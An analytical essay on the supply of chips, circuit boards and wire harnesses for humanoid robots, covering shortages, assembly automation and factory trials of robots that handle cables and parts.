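The market for mature-node chips is tight again, this time because AI data centres need large numbers of power chips, which mostly come from 8-inch plants. Meanwhile the largest manufacturers, TSMC and Samsung, have been closing 8-inch capacity in favour of more profitable products. World 8-inch capacity was set to fall by 2.4% in 2026, according to I-Connect007's *Rising AI-Driven Demand for Power ICs and Capacity Cuts*. The ten largest contract manufacturers are using nearly 90% of their 8-inch capacity, up from about 80% in 2025, according to TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs* (2026). Prices rose by 5 to 15% in the first half of 2026, and TrendForce's *AI Component Capacity Squeeze and Foundry Output Cuts* (2026) forecasts further increases into 2027. Chip designers generally expect this squeeze to outlast the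 one after the pandemic, according to Liu's *Mature-node chip scramble may persist through 2028* (2026).

New capacity is mostly for 12-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area of 8-inch wafers, so each chip costs less. Chinese manufacturers account for nearly 70% of the expansion for mature chips.

The United States is trying to discourage its firms from relying on those plants. It already charges a 50% tariff on Chinese chips, and a further tariff, now at zero, is due to rise on 23 June 2027 to a rate not yet announced (Thompson Hine, *USTR Issues Affirmative Determination in China Semiconductor Section 301 Investigation*, 2026). A separate 25% tariff on certain chips began in January 2026 and at first did not cover products containing them, according to JD Supra's *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip?*. Europe is focusing on new plants, and DW reports that TSMC is due to open one in Dresden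 in 2027.

Chip tariffs alone would hardly slow a robot maker. If a $35,000 parts bill included $500 of Chinese mature-node chips, a 50% tariff would add $250, or 0.7%, to the total. An export ban like the one on Nexperia's Chinese plants would be a much greater threat.

### Could a robot industry make its own chips?

The quantity of silicon is small. As a rough estimate, each of the 168 switches might take 10 square millimetres of wafer, each microcontroller 20, and each of the other 12 chips on a joint's board 3. The 28 joints then need about 3,250 square millimetres. An 8-inch wafer has 31,400, and if 80% of that becomes working chips, one wafer supplies nearly eight robots. A million robots a year would need about 130,000 wafers, or 11,000 a month. Many mature-node fabs process 20,000 to 50,000 a month, so a single plant could supply the joint electronics for more than a million robots.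 (Whether chips would limit the growth of a much larger robot industry is a separate dispute, and it mainly concerns advanced processors.)

No robot maker runs such a plant today, because its own robots would use only a small part of the output. At 30,000 wafers a month, a fab could make the joint chips for all the humanoids built in 2025 in about two days. A fab costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more and has to run nearly full to pay for itself, so a robot maker that owned one would have to sell almost all its chips to other industries.

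The variety of chips is a greater obstacle than the quantity. Power switches, microcontrollers, precise sensors and memory each need a different sequence of manufacturing steps, and often different machines. One fab can run several processes, but each additional process requires engineers, test wafers and months of adjustment. TrendForce says a new product usually takes nearly a year to go from finished design to mass production, even at an experienced manufacturer. The fab would also depend on suppliers of masks, pure gases, chemicals and spare parts. The NASA team allowed 7 tons for its lunar factory's chip-making equipment, and a single modern lithography machine can weigh more than that.

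Robot makers could shorten the list of chips by redesigning their boards. The same microcontroller could serve every joint, with different software for a knee and a finger. A knee could use four small switches in parallel instead of one large one. Robots could still be useful with much lower performance, since Fanuc's robots were helping to build other robots in 1981 with the chips of that time. A fab with 1990s technology could probably make adequate joint electronics, though the boards would be larger and the central computer would still have to come from elsewhere.

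Combining several functions in one chip also shortens the list. The Texas Instruments board, for example, puts two switches and their gate driver in a single package. But combined parts are usually less interchangeable than simple ones. When Nexperia's transistors ran short, carmakers could turn to Infineon, Rohm, Onsemi, Renesas or STMicroelectronics for near-identical ones. A robot maker that ran out of a specialised power chip would probably have to redesign the board.

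## Making and assembling circuit boards

Chips need a circuit board to connect them to power and to one another. Two separate industries produce finished boards. Fabricators make the bare board, a sheet of glass fibre and resin with copper tracks on and inside it. Assemblers then solder the components to it.

### Bare boards

A fabricator starts with laminate, which is glass cloth set in hard resin with copper foil on both sides. The standard grade, FR-4, uses epoxy. Machines coat the copper with photoresist, a light-sensitive film, and a laser hardens the film where the tracks will run. One bath washes off the soft film, a second etches away the bare copper, and a third strips the hardened film from the tracks.

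To make a multilayer board, the fabricator stacks etched sheets with prepreg (glass cloth in half-cured resin) between them, and a hot press bonds the stack. Drills make holes through it, and plating baths line the holes with copper to connect the layers. After etching the outer tracks, the fabricator covers the board with solder mask, a coating that leaves only the soldering pads bare. A thin finish, often gold over nickel, keeps the pads from tarnishing. Finally, a tester touches probes to the pads to check every connection.

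Plants differ, so the division of work below is partly a judgement.

| Step | Automation | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging and etching | Conveyors carry panels through the baths | Load panels, check faults that cameras flag |
| Lamination | The press runs by itself | Stack and align layers in many plants |
| Drilling | Automatic, including bit changes | Load panels, refill bit magazines |
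| Copper plating | Hoists or conveyors move the panels | Analyse and correct the baths, clean tanks |
| Solder mask and finish | Mostly automatic | Load panels, inspect their appearance |
| Electrical test | Automatic | Set up the tester, confirm and repair faults |

Such a plant needs a lot of equipment and few people. Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories (SEL), an American maker of control equipment for power grids, decided to make its own boards when they were in short supply, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *A Homegrown Solution* (2023). It began building a $100 million factory in Idaho in spring 2021 and started production about two years later (SEL, 2023). *SEL Breaks Ground in Moscow* (Williams, 2021) reported that the company expected to employ about 60 people there, which implies about $1.7 million of investment per job. Making its own boards raised SEL's closure,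 but an outside firm supplied equipment such as the 25-metre line that applies the gold finish (Matties, *A Look Inside SEL's New PCB Factory*, 2023).

### Ten thousand components in 23 minutes

A printer first pushes solder paste through a stencil, a thin metal sheet with openings over the board's pads. A placement machine then picks components from reels of tape with suction nozzles, checks each one with a camera and sets it in the paste. An oven melts the paste to form the joints. Cameras inspect the visible joints, and X-rays show the ones hidden under chips.

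ASMPT (2025), a leading maker of placement machines, says its fastest head places up to 52,500 components an hour with an accuracy of 25 micrometres. A more flexible head places 28,000 an hour, and one for large, heavy parts places 6,000.

Suppose that a humanoid has 28 joint boards with 150 components each, mostly resistors and capacitors around the 16 or so chips. That makes 4,200 components. Allowing another 5,800 for the hands, main computer, battery and power supply brings the total to 10,000. At the top speed, one machine would place them in

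10,000 / 52,500 = 0.19 hours, or about 11 minutes.

Machines place components below their top speed on real boards, because some parts take longer to place and the machines have to wait for boards and reels. At half the top speed, placing one humanoid's components takes 23 minutes. Running 6,000 hours a year at that pace, one machine could place the components for 15,750 humanoids, nearly as many as the world built in 2025. A million humanoids a year would need 64 machines, which at 1.1 by 2.4 metres each would cover about 170 square metres, less than a tennis court. Even if the assumed number of components is several times too low, placement will not limit robot production.

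The labour takes longer than the placement. One or two operators usually tend a line, and two would add about 46 minutes of labour per robot if the line built nothing else. Whole factories use more labour. *Siemens Elektronikwerk Amberg* (Büttner, 2015) reports that Siemens's plant in Amberg, Germany, which makes industrial controllers, processed 3 billion components a year with 1,000 employees. At 2,000 hours per employee, 10,000 components would take 6.7 hours, including everything else those employees did. An old I-Connect007 benchmark of 4.6 million components a year per operator or inspector gives 4.3 hours. The highest of these figures is about an eighth of the estimated labour in a humanoid's reducers.

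### Changing from one board to the next

A line has to stop when it switches products, and frequent switches can cost more output than a slow machine. SMT007 Magazine (2025) compares a machine that places 50,000 components an hour but needs 45 minutes to change over with one that places 35,000 and needs 10 minutes. For a batch of N components, the two take equally long when

N / 50,000 + 0.75 = N / 35,000 + 0.17,

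which gives N of about 68,000. The slower machine wins on any smaller batch. With 150 components per board, that means batches of up to about 450 joint boards, enough for 16 humanoids. A company still building prototypes would rarely order more.

Stupelis (2025), in *Research of Changeover Process in Automotive Company Using SMED Method*, recorded 443 changeovers on two lines at a maker of car electronics. In January 2025, changeovers took about 14 minutes each, and the two lines lost 56 hours of production to them. Operators changed the stencil, the blades that spread the paste and the support under the board. On one line they also changed placement heads and nozzles. Operators also loaded new programs, scanned codes and waited for the last boards to leave the oven.

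In February, operators fetched the tools before stopping the line and put them away after restarting it, and the average fell to about 12 minutes. Some of the improvement may have had other causes, since January included the return from the winter holidays and the product mix changed. Many of the remedies were simple. Operators had spent a minute and a half looking for blades in a badly labelled cabinet and had torn open component packaging by hand.

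Large contract manufacturers aim for changeovers of less than 10 minutes, using dedicated setup technicians and carts of reels prepared in advance (I-Connect007). Siemens's Amberg factory makes 350 changeovers a day across 1,200 products, according to Smart Industry's *A factory of the future...in Amberg*. If each took 12 minutes, its lines would lose a combined 70 hours a day. Mobile robots look suited to fetching stencils and reels, and Siemens plans to use driverless vehicles and humanoids for logistics in a new Amberg factory (Evertiq, 2026). A robot industry with settled designs could avoid most changeovers by running one board on one line for months.

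### What stays manual

The Japanese machine maker Fuji says its standard placement machines can handle parts 200 millimetres square that weigh 2 kilograms, Evertiq (2026) reports. For odd-shaped parts, long pins are now a bigger problem than size or weight, because they have to go through holes in the board and bend easily. Connectors often have such pins, since solder on the surface alone might not survive repeated plugging and unplugging. A wave or small fountain of molten solder then fixes the inserted pins from below. People still insert many of these parts by hand, especially in small batches, where a special gripper would never pay for itself.

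Robots can spray the protective coating that some boards need, but workers often mask the connectors first. Workers also connect boards for the functional test, which powers up each board and checks that it works.

Inspection produces false alarms, which people have to sort from real faults. Siemens says software that reduces false alarms raised first-pass yield, the share of boards that pass on the first attempt, by 42% at its Rastatt plant. Yield cannot exceed 100%, so it must have been about 70% or lower before, and many of the rejected boards were presumably good.

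Real faults need repair. ManufacturingTomorrow's *ASM SMT Line vs Panasonic NPM*, a trade article, reports 280 defects per million for very small components on one automotive line. At that rate, a humanoid's 10,000 components would include about three faults. If each took ten minutes to fix, repairs would take longer than placing all the components. The functional test often shows only that the board doesn't work, so a technician also has to find the fault, which may be a cracked joint, a wrong part or a design mistake.

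### Robots at the soldering bench

In the best factory trial, a two-armed robot took over a soldering job on a motor production line in South Korea. It picked up each motor, put three cables through holes in the motor's circuit board and soldered them (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*). The cables were at most 0.6 millimetres narrower than the holes. Machines already did most of the other work on the line, but skilled workers had always done this step.

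The robot ran for 5 hours and 10 minutes and processed 108 motors. Of its 324 insertions and solderings, 322 succeeded. It took 159 seconds per motor, compared with 141 seconds for experienced workers. A worker still loaded and unloaded the cell every 12 to 15 minutes, and found and repaired the two failures during routine checks.

Each task needed less than 20 minutes of recorded training data, but development and installation took more than a year. The researchers all work for Neuromeka, the company that developed the system. They estimate that it would raise the output of the whole motor line by only about 5%, because soldering is a small part of the 53 minutes of work in each motor. A general-purpose robot model given the same amount of training data did worse than their specialised controllers, but such models are improving quickly, so this result may not last.

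*Learn to Position* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that inserts power transistors, whose three pins must enter three holes at once. Pins bend, the gripper holds the part slightly askew, and holes vary from board to board. The robot detects when the pins hit the board, tries nearby positions and learns where the holes usually are. Over ten boards with nine transistors each, it averaged about 43 seconds a board, compared with 107 for a robot that searched along a fixed line. It needed 73 seconds for the first board and about 40 for most later ones. When the search fails, a person has to step in.

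*MCFR* (2026) reports a 99.25% success rate for the small connectors that join one board to another, over eight types with 50 trials each. That is three failures in 400, or 7,500 per million. The Neuromeka robot's two failures in 324 come to about 6,200 per million. Both rates are more than 20 times the placement line's 280 per million. There were too few trials to measure the rates precisely, but the gap is large enough to explain why a person still stands by. Even so, a robot that fails once in 150 attempts can save a lot of labour if a test catches the failure and the repair takes less than a minute, as it did in Korea.

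### Glass cloth and the shortage of 2026

A board assembler buys bare boards, and a fabricator buys nearly everything that goes into them. Specialised suppliers provide the glass cloth, resin, copper foil, photoresist and plating chemicals, along with the carbide drill bits, which wear out quickly.

AI data centres are now taking much of this supply. A typical board has around 12 layers, while boards for AI servers are moving to 40 to 60 or more. Each added layer uses more glass and copper. Robots don't need such elaborate boards, but laminate makers earn more from advanced grades and are moving capacity away from FR-4.

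Goh (2026), chief operating officer of the board supplier Confidee, reports in *Global shortage of glass fiber cloth continues* that by March 2026, delivery of FR-4 from two large makers took about four weeks instead of the usual three days. In Evertiq's *PCB, copper & laminate supply update* (2026), he writes that by November, laminate and prepreg cost 3.5 to 4.5 times as much as in January 2025, and drill bit prices had risen by more than 50% since late 2025. Most board makers were getting less laminate than they had ordered.

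The Global Electronics Association doesn't expect the circuit-board shortage to ease much before mid-2028, according to Evertiq's *PCB shortage could rival 2021 chip crisis, industry association warns* (2026). Bookings for boards rose by 56.1% in the year to September, while shipments rose by 13.3%. Bookings probably exaggerate the need, because worried customers order early or twice, and the association accepts that demand could fall in 2027. But the shortage is already affecting other manufacturers. Canon has doubled its estimate of lost medical-equipment sales to about ¥90 billion, and some board orders take up to 30 months, according to TechRadar's *First RAM, now circuit boards*.

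For a robot maker, delays matter much more than price, as they do with magnets and cheap chips. If the laminate and prepreg in a humanoid cost $10 in early 2025, they would cost about $40 now, and the extra $30 would add about 0.1% to a $35,000 parts bill. But the largest data-centre companies are reserving supply, so smaller customers must wait. More than 90% of boards come from Asia, so a robot maker elsewhere has few local alternatives.

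Glass cloth consists mainly of silicon, oxygen, calcium and aluminium, all common elements, so it would hardly count as an obstacle in the NASA team's calculation for the chemical elements. But only a handful of large manufacturers make the cloth, and new plants take years to open. A new copper foil plant in Malaysia, for example, will not start production until April 2031. Cheap appliances often use laminate made with paper instead of glass, but it would be a poor substitute in a small, hot joint board with several layers.

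### The placement line and the repair bench

A placement line is highly automated but has very little closure because, like von Neumann's kinematic machine, it depends on a supply of finished parts. The placement machine contains motors, encoders, cameras and circuit boards, most of which a robot industry would need to make anyway.

Repairing circuit boards takes simple supplies and human skill. A repair bench needs solder, flux, a hot iron and a microscope, most of which a modest workshop could make. The technician has to work out why a board failed, then remove a part without damaging those around it. AI will probably be able to help with the diagnosis before robots can do the physical work well.

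Better robots could take over the work at this bench without new factories, but producing more glass cloth requires furnaces and looms. Didrik Bech of Confidee said in July 2026 that he expected no increase in capacity before late 2027.

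## Wire harnesses, cables and other flexible parts

Wires connect a robot's circuit boards, motors, sensors and battery. A wire harness uses ordinary copper, plastic insulation, stamped metal terminals and moulded housings, but it is hard to make without people because it bends.

### Why a cable is harder to handle than a bracket

Because a bracket's shape is known from its drawing, a robot's software needs only six numbers to describe where it is, three for position and three for orientation. For a cable, the software must also describe the shape, which can change. If it models the cable as a chain of 20 short, stiff pieces that can bend in two directions and twist at each of the 19 joints, it needs 63 numbers.

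Those numbers change as soon as the robot touches the cable. Lifting one end drags the rest along, and a cable fresh from the reel tries to curl up again. Aaron Hall, an engineer at Nissan, calls a wire "unpredictable and almost uncontrollable" unless you hold all of it, in Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Has the wire harness finally become robot-ready?*

Cameras help less with cables than with rigid parts such as brackets. Cables cross and hide one another, and the gripper covers the plug when the view matters most. Kim and colleagues, whose robot soldered cables to motors in South Korea, found depth cameras unreliable for thin or shiny parts and used ordinary colour images instead.

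When a robot inserts a connector, force matters as much as position. *PaCo-VLA* (2026) compared three ways of controlling how a robot pushes, testing each on 30 connector insertions. Its proposed method, which adjusts how readily the arm yields on contact, succeeded 27 times, while the other two succeeded 18 and 11 times. The least successful method touched the socket correctly in 16 trials, so it failed five times after reaching the right place. Touch can also compensate when the robot's view is blocked. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026), touch sensors raised the success rate for inserting a plug by 31.7 percentage points for a robot without a wrist camera.

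A wire also buckles if the robot pushes it from too far back. A straight, solid copper wire half a millimetre thick, held 20 millimetres from its tip, buckles at about 2 newtons. Held 10 millimetres from the tip, it buckles at about 9 newtons, because halving the free length quadruples the force needed to buckle it. The robot therefore has to grip close to the tip, where the wires already in the connector get in its way. In a project by Nissan and the University of Tennessee, a robot repeatedly pushed a 1.6-millimetre terminal into a 1.8-millimetre opening, but the task became much harder as the connector filled up.

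Other soft parts are difficult for different reasons. A rubber seal stretches, so the robot has to control its length as well as its path around the groove. Tape sticks at the first touch, so the robot rarely gets a second try. The robot has to push a hose hard over a fitting slightly wider than its bore, even though the hose bends. A soft skin is a sheet, which can fold in more ways than a cable.

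Clothing factories provide some evidence on how well robots handle soft sheets. The Chinese company Aitu says its robots separate pieces of fabric with 97% success, but only for one product category and one type of fabric, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). In *A Deployment Case Study in Robotic Apparel Automation* (2026), engineers temporarily stiffened denim so that a robot with a suction gripper could handle it. The robot succeeded in 90% of trials on a factory floor, and the wash jeans already go through can remove the stiffener.

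### How people and machines make a harness

To make a harness, machines first cut the wire, strip the insulation from its ends and crimp a metal terminal onto each end, squeezing it until it grips the copper. The terminals then go into plastic housings. Some factories use machines for this step too when the wires are separate, according to *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (Choi, Seo and colleagues, 2026). In ribbon cables, the wires are joined side by side, so moving one terminal disturbs its neighbours, and people still insert most of the terminals by hand.

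Assemblers next lay the wires on an assembly board, a large panel with a drawing of the harness and pins that hold the wires in shape. They guide each wire along the drawing, repeatedly checking the documents for its route and end points, according to the trade journal Assembly Magazine. They tape the bundle once all the wires are in place. Machines for taping, fitting clips and routing wires are starting to appear, mostly for small sections of a harness. Workers then thread the finished harness into the car or robot and plug it in, often in places they can barely see.

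Siemens' *Modernizing wire harness manufacturing with a model based approach* (2020) reports that about 85% of all harness-making operations are manual. Siemens sells software for this industry and may prefer a high figure, but Ingo Busch of Audi, which buys harnesses, similarly told Automotive Manufacturing Solutions that large parts of manufacturing and assembly are no more than about 10% automated.

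Variety is one reason. Volkswagen has more than 1,000 variants of one connector system, which can combine into around 200,000 configurations, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Wire harness manufacturing 2026*. Car harnesses are often made in small batches, sometimes of one, and manual labour makes up as much as 95% of their cost, according to an older article in Assembly Magazine. Makers have therefore focused more on finding cheaper labour than on getting better machines.

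Low wages make this a sensible choice. A $400,000 robot cell that replaced four workers would pay for itself in two years if each worker cost $50,000 a year, but in ten if each cost $10,000. By then the carmaker would probably have replaced the model and its harness. *Focus on higher automation*, published by Komax, a leading maker of wire-processing machines, argues that this strategy is reaching its limits as wages rise. A robot that could learn a new harness in an hour would also be easier to justify, because its cost could be spread over several models.

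### Robots with plugs and cables

In a test close to factory conditions, the Canadian company Sanctuary AI used its robotic hands to push flexible wired plugs into targets moving on a live conveyor at a large car-parts supplier, according to The Robot Report's *Sanctuary AI validates physical AI performance at Tier 1 automotive supplier* (2026).

Kim and colleagues' soldering robot also worked on a live production line. It used learned control only where the cables and motors varied, and fixed movements everywhere else. A sensor under the motor measured the load, and when a cable jammed, the robot pulled it back a few millimetres and tried again.

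*Contact Harness* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a general-purpose AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to insert plugs into sockets, with written instructions and no training for the task. The model chose each movement based on camera images and readings of force and touch. Each decision took seconds, but contact can change within hundredths of a second, so a separate controller limited the force in the meantime. The robot tried 15 kinds of plug, ten times each. Every trial began with the plug already in the gripper and the socket in view.

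Choi and colleagues instead built a machine for a single product, a six-wire ribbon cable with a housing at each end. It has twelve small motors and no cameras. Guides line up the terminals, and the machine tilts and slides the housing against them, much as a person would. An oscillating motion works the terminals past the catches inside the housing, and a clamp pushes them fully in. A person or another robot still has to feed in the cable.

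*Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot trained on about 100 human demonstrations of each phase to unplug a fibre-optic cable, clean its tip and plug it back in. The team's previous system matched camera images to computer models of each connector. It worked under controlled conditions, but switching to even a similar connector with a different number of contacts required a lot of reprogramming.

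| Experiment | Success | Robot's time | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctuary AI, moving targets | Over 99.5% | 2.54 s | Matched the existing line |
| Kim and colleagues, cables soldered to motors | 322 of 324 | 159 s for three cables | 141 s for a person |
| Shan and colleagues, 15 kinds of plug | 136 of 150 | 378 s | – |
| Choi and colleagues, ribbon cable | 67 of 80 | 33 s at half speed | – |
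| He and colleagues, fibre-optic cable | 76% | – | – |

Sanctuary's result is the most impressive, but humanoid.guide's *Sanctuary AI deploys its Physical AI on industrial robots* reports only 313 insertions in 40 minutes. A success rate above 99.5% allows at most one failure in 313. With so few trials, the true failure rate could still be around 1.5%, far too high for a line that makes thousands of insertions a day without supervision. The figures also come from the company itself.

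Both of the soldering robot's failures occurred because its software registered a cable as inserted too early, and the cable later came loose. This kind of error is worse than a plain miss because the robot continues without detecting it.

The other three tests were further from factory conditions. Choi and colleagues describe their machine as a laboratory prototype. In their test, He and colleagues left every other port on the board empty, whereas cables in a busy data centre can be less than a millimetre apart. They have also designed a test board for car-harness work, with eight connectors and routing clips, but left the results for later.

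GPT-6 Astra was slow mainly because it spent so long thinking. Thinking and observation together took up 90% of each trial. For one kind of power plug, the average time fell from 315 seconds to 183 when the model ran in a faster mode, and to 96 when it could also remember earlier attempts. Much of the remaining speed gap may close as models improve, without any change to the arm. Small plugs were harder, and the robot inserted micro-USB plugs only seven times out of ten.

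Small failure rates add up over a whole robot. Suppose 28 cables with a plug at each end connect a humanoid's joints. If each plug goes in 90.7% of the time, as in the GPT-6 Astra trials, about five of the 56 plugs fail, and fewer than one robot in 200 has every plug go in on the first attempt. If the success rate per plug were 99.5%, about three robots in four would have every plug go in on the first attempt.

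None of these five experiments included laying wires along a board or taping them, which take up much of a harness worker's day. In *RoboARC* (2026), a set of manipulation puzzles for AI agents, the best agent solved 96% of the puzzles with rigid interlocking parts in the easier of two settings. No agent could splice wires in either setting, even when given six hours, but this is only weak evidence because there was just one splicing task.

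Factories may soon provide better evidence. ChinaTechNews' *China Claims Initial Scale Deployment Achievement of Embodied AI* (2026) reports that THB, one of China's largest makers of car wiring, agreed in June 2026 to use robots from Tashi Zhihang (TARS in English) to pick up, route and plug in cables. TARS's *From Mind to Hand* (2026) also advertises a Guinness World Record for precise harness assembly. But the ChinaTechNews article doesn't give a success rate or the number of robots, so the agreement mainly shows that a large manufacturer is willing to try them.

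### When the Ukrainian plants stopped

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 showed how much European carmakers depended on harness workers. Ukraine had 17 harness plants, the third most among low-cost countries after Romania and Morocco, according to Assembly Magazine's *European Automakers Scramble to Secure Wiring Harness Suppliers* (2022). Within weeks, Porsche suspended production in Leipzig, shortages hit some Volkswagen plants, and BMW warned of interruptions, Amann and Carey reported for Reuters. Each harness fits a particular model, so carmakers could not buy replacements off the shelf.

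The German supplier Leoni had two plants in western Ukraine. *Bomb shelters and bedlam* (Hetzner, 2022) describes how mothers left for the border with their children, some men went to fight, and those who stayed ran to an air-raid bunker every day. By 23 March the company was back to 40% of capacity and was adding a night shift, despite a curfew, to reach 70% (European Rubber Journal, *Leoni restarts automotive wire production in Ukraine*, 2022).

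Meanwhile, Leoni set up duplicate production in Romania, Serbia and three places in North Africa. By 10 May, some lines for simpler harnesses were running there, but the complex ones would take months, Bloomberg (2022) reported. AutoTechInsight's *Russia-Ukraine conflict* reported that the Japanese supplier Sumitomo Electric moved its Ukrainian work to Romania and Morocco at a cost of perhaps $84 million, and that Volkswagen and BMW looked for substitutes from as far away as China and Mexico. Leoni's Ukrainian plants later returned to almost their pre-war output, according to CarSifu's *Ukraine wiring harness output close to pre war levels*.

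Leoni and Sumitomo moved the work to other workers instead of automating it. This fits the low level of automation Audi reports, though an emergency leaves little time to develop machines, and the war also disrupted deliveries. The speed of the recovery matters more for the production loop. Suppliers could copy a simple harness line in about ten weeks because it needs little special equipment, whereas new mines take many years to open. If robots learned to do this work, harness production could probably grow almost as fast as the number of robots available for it.

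### Designing the cable out

Engineers can also change the harness to suit the robot. Next2OEM, a German research project that includes Audi, designed a harness together with the process and machines for making it. The connectors were easy to reach and the wires followed predictable routes. Busch puts automation in the demonstrator at around 90%, against at most about 10% in ordinary production. The project's example was a centre-console harness with only 85 lines in its bill of materials, so the result may not carry over to a whole car's harness.

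Using fewer types of connector also helps. When Volkswagen replaced several separate connectors with one modular design, manufacturing time in one case fell to 18% of its previous level.

Zonal wiring shortens the cables by connecting each device to a nearby controller and the controllers to a central computer. BMW's latest cars use this layout, which saves 600 metres of wire and about 30% of the harness's weight. Tesla halved its wiring from 3 kilometres in the Model S to 1.5 in the Model 3, with a long-term goal of 100 metres, according to Assembly Magazine. Tesla also applied for a patent on stiffer wiring that robots can handle more easily, after Elon Musk admitted that trying to automate work such as cable handling had been a mistake. But zonal wiring moves some of the difficulty to the controllers, where many plugs have to fit into a small space.

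A flat flexible circuit replaces a bundle of wires with copper tracks on a thin plastic film. A fabricator etches the tracks much like those on a circuit board, so nobody has to route or tape individual wires. The film folds well but tolerates twisting poorly, and thin tracks carry less current than thick wires. The circuit still has to be plugged in at both ends.

Fanuc removed every cable from a motor controller in the 1980s, but eliminating cables from humanoids is harder because power and data have to cross dozens of moving joints.

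### The robot's own wiring

Workers still do some of the wiring inside robots by hand, as they did on the Korean motor line until the soldering robot took over. Molex, which sells connectors, warns that hand-routed wiring makes it hard to move from prototypes to mass production. This supports the idea that a robot's harness is among its least automated parts, although no study appears to have compared all the parts of a humanoid.

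A humanoid's wires also have to survive constant movement. A bend radius of less than 30 millimetres is normal in humanoid joints and hands, according to Siemens' *Wire harness design for humanoid robots*. Bending stretches the outside of a copper strand by a fraction roughly equal to the strand's thickness divided by twice the bend radius. At 30 millimetres, a solid wire half a millimetre thick stretches by 0.8%, enough to crack it after repeated bending, while a strand of 0.08 millimetres stretches by 0.13%. Moving joints therefore need cables made of many fine strands, which are floppier than solid wire and so harder for another robot to fit.

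*Humanoid Robot with Advanced Wiring Assembly* (2026), a US patent application, describes a robot whose wires run through the centre of each joint, where they twist instead of bending sharply and nothing can pinch them. Each bundle connects one actuator's circuit board only to the next, so no wire crosses more than one joint. The patent analysts GreyB list an application with the same title under the American company Figure.

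The arm in the application has six actuators between the torso and the hand. If each actuator and the hand had its own cable from the torso, and each actuator's electronics sat on the torso side of its joint, the cables would cross joints 21 times (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6). Linking the actuators and hand in a chain reduces this to six. But the cable nearest the torso then has to carry the current for the whole arm, and a break there cuts off everything beyond it.

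Other companies are working on the same problem. In May 2026, Agility Robotics received a patent for a design that holds slack wire in a channel along the joint's axis, with a flexible retainer at each end (Fermier, Sprenger and Thrush, 2026). Boston Dynamics removed the wires that crossed the rotating parts of its Atlas humanoid because they kept breaking, according to SlashGear's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas Robot Just Got A Major Upgrade*. The company wanted joints that can turn continuously, which would wind up an ordinary cable. Such joints need something like sliding contacts, which also wear.

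Atlas also shows how modules can reduce the work. Boston Dynamics engineers explain in a webinar that its joints use only two types of actuator and that the same arm fits either side of the body. If a limb arrives already wired and tested, the final assembler makes only a few connections at the shoulder or hip. The rest of the wiring is done where the limb is built, and a fixture there can hold each joint in the same position every time.

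An assembler still has to install the wires. In the patent application where the wires run through the joints, the assembler pushes a tool through the hollow centre of the actuator, attaches it to the connector and pulls the bundle through. The assembler then slides a nut over the tool to secure the connector and removes the tool. A purpose-built machine could probably perform this sequence for a large elbow joint. Fingers leave much less room, and a dexterous hand may have dozens of actuators and touch sensors to connect.

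## Trials and expert judgement on the human work that remains

A robot that can insert a plug in a test may still be too slow, or break down too often, to replace the worker who does it all day. Since 2025, several companies have run humanoids in working factories long enough to give some idea of their speed and reliability.

### Loading sheet metal at BMW

For much of 2025, BMW used a Figure 02 humanoid in the body shop of its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robot took three sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture to within 5 millimetres, and ordinary robot arms then welded them. Figure reports that the robot ran for more than 1,250 hours over 11 months and loaded more than 90,000 parts.

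A total of 1,250 hours over 11 months averages 5.2 hours per weekday, about half the ten-hour shift that Figure says the robot worked. Figure also mentions "six months of daily runtime", over which the same total would average 9.6 hours per weekday. The robot therefore probably worked full shifts for only about half of the period. BMW told Fortune (2025) that until March 2025 a single robot had practised outside production hours, although Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, had written in February of a "fleet" performing "end-to-end operations".

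Loading 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours works out to one set of three every 150 seconds, but the job required one every 84 seconds. The robot may have been slow, or the running time may include waiting for the line. Figure also aimed for correct placement in more than 99% of cycles and no human interventions, but it published no results for either. At 84 seconds per cycle, a ten-hour shift has about 430 cycles, so a robot that got 99% of them right would make about four mistakes per shift and would have to correct them itself to avoid human intervention.

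In 2026, BMW gave the next model, Figure 03, a harder job. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot sorts them into a trolley in the order assembly workers will need them, according to Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) adds that the parts may have shifted or turned and some hide others, so the robot has to correct its movements as it goes. Neither company's account gives hours, speeds or interventions. BMW's head of logistics at the plant told the New York Times in August that the robots are "still slower than humans", as Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reports.

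### Shorter trials

*Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026) describes three rounds of tests by Xiaomi, the Chinese phone and car maker. *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* (heise online) covers package sorting by Figure 03 robots. Xinhua gives results for the G2, an industrial robot from the Chinese company PIABOT.

| Trial | Length | Robot's result | Person's result |
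|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, sheet metal | 1,250 hours | 72 parts an hour | – |
| Figure 03, packages | 10 hours | 12,732 sorted | 12,924 sorted |
| Xiaomi, fitting nuts, March 2026 | 3 hours | 90.2% success | – |
| Xiaomi, sorting trim, November 2026 | 8 hours | Not published | – |
| G2, electronics factory | 8 hours | 2,283 tasks, no errors | – |
| G2, tapping holes | – | 12.9 seconds at best | About 18 seconds |

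Robots can now match or beat a person's speed on narrow, repetitive jobs. The G2's record of 2,283 tasks without an error is also impressive, but a robot that failed once in 760 tasks on average would have about a 5% chance of matching it. At that rate, it would stop three times in a normal shift.

Figure later kept the package sorting going for 200 hours, with minor errors such as a dropped package. A battery lasts about four hours, so the robots took turns, and the run is weak evidence of how long any one of them can work without a fault. Limited battery life also raises the number of robots a factory needs. If charging took two hours, three robots could keep two workplaces staffed.

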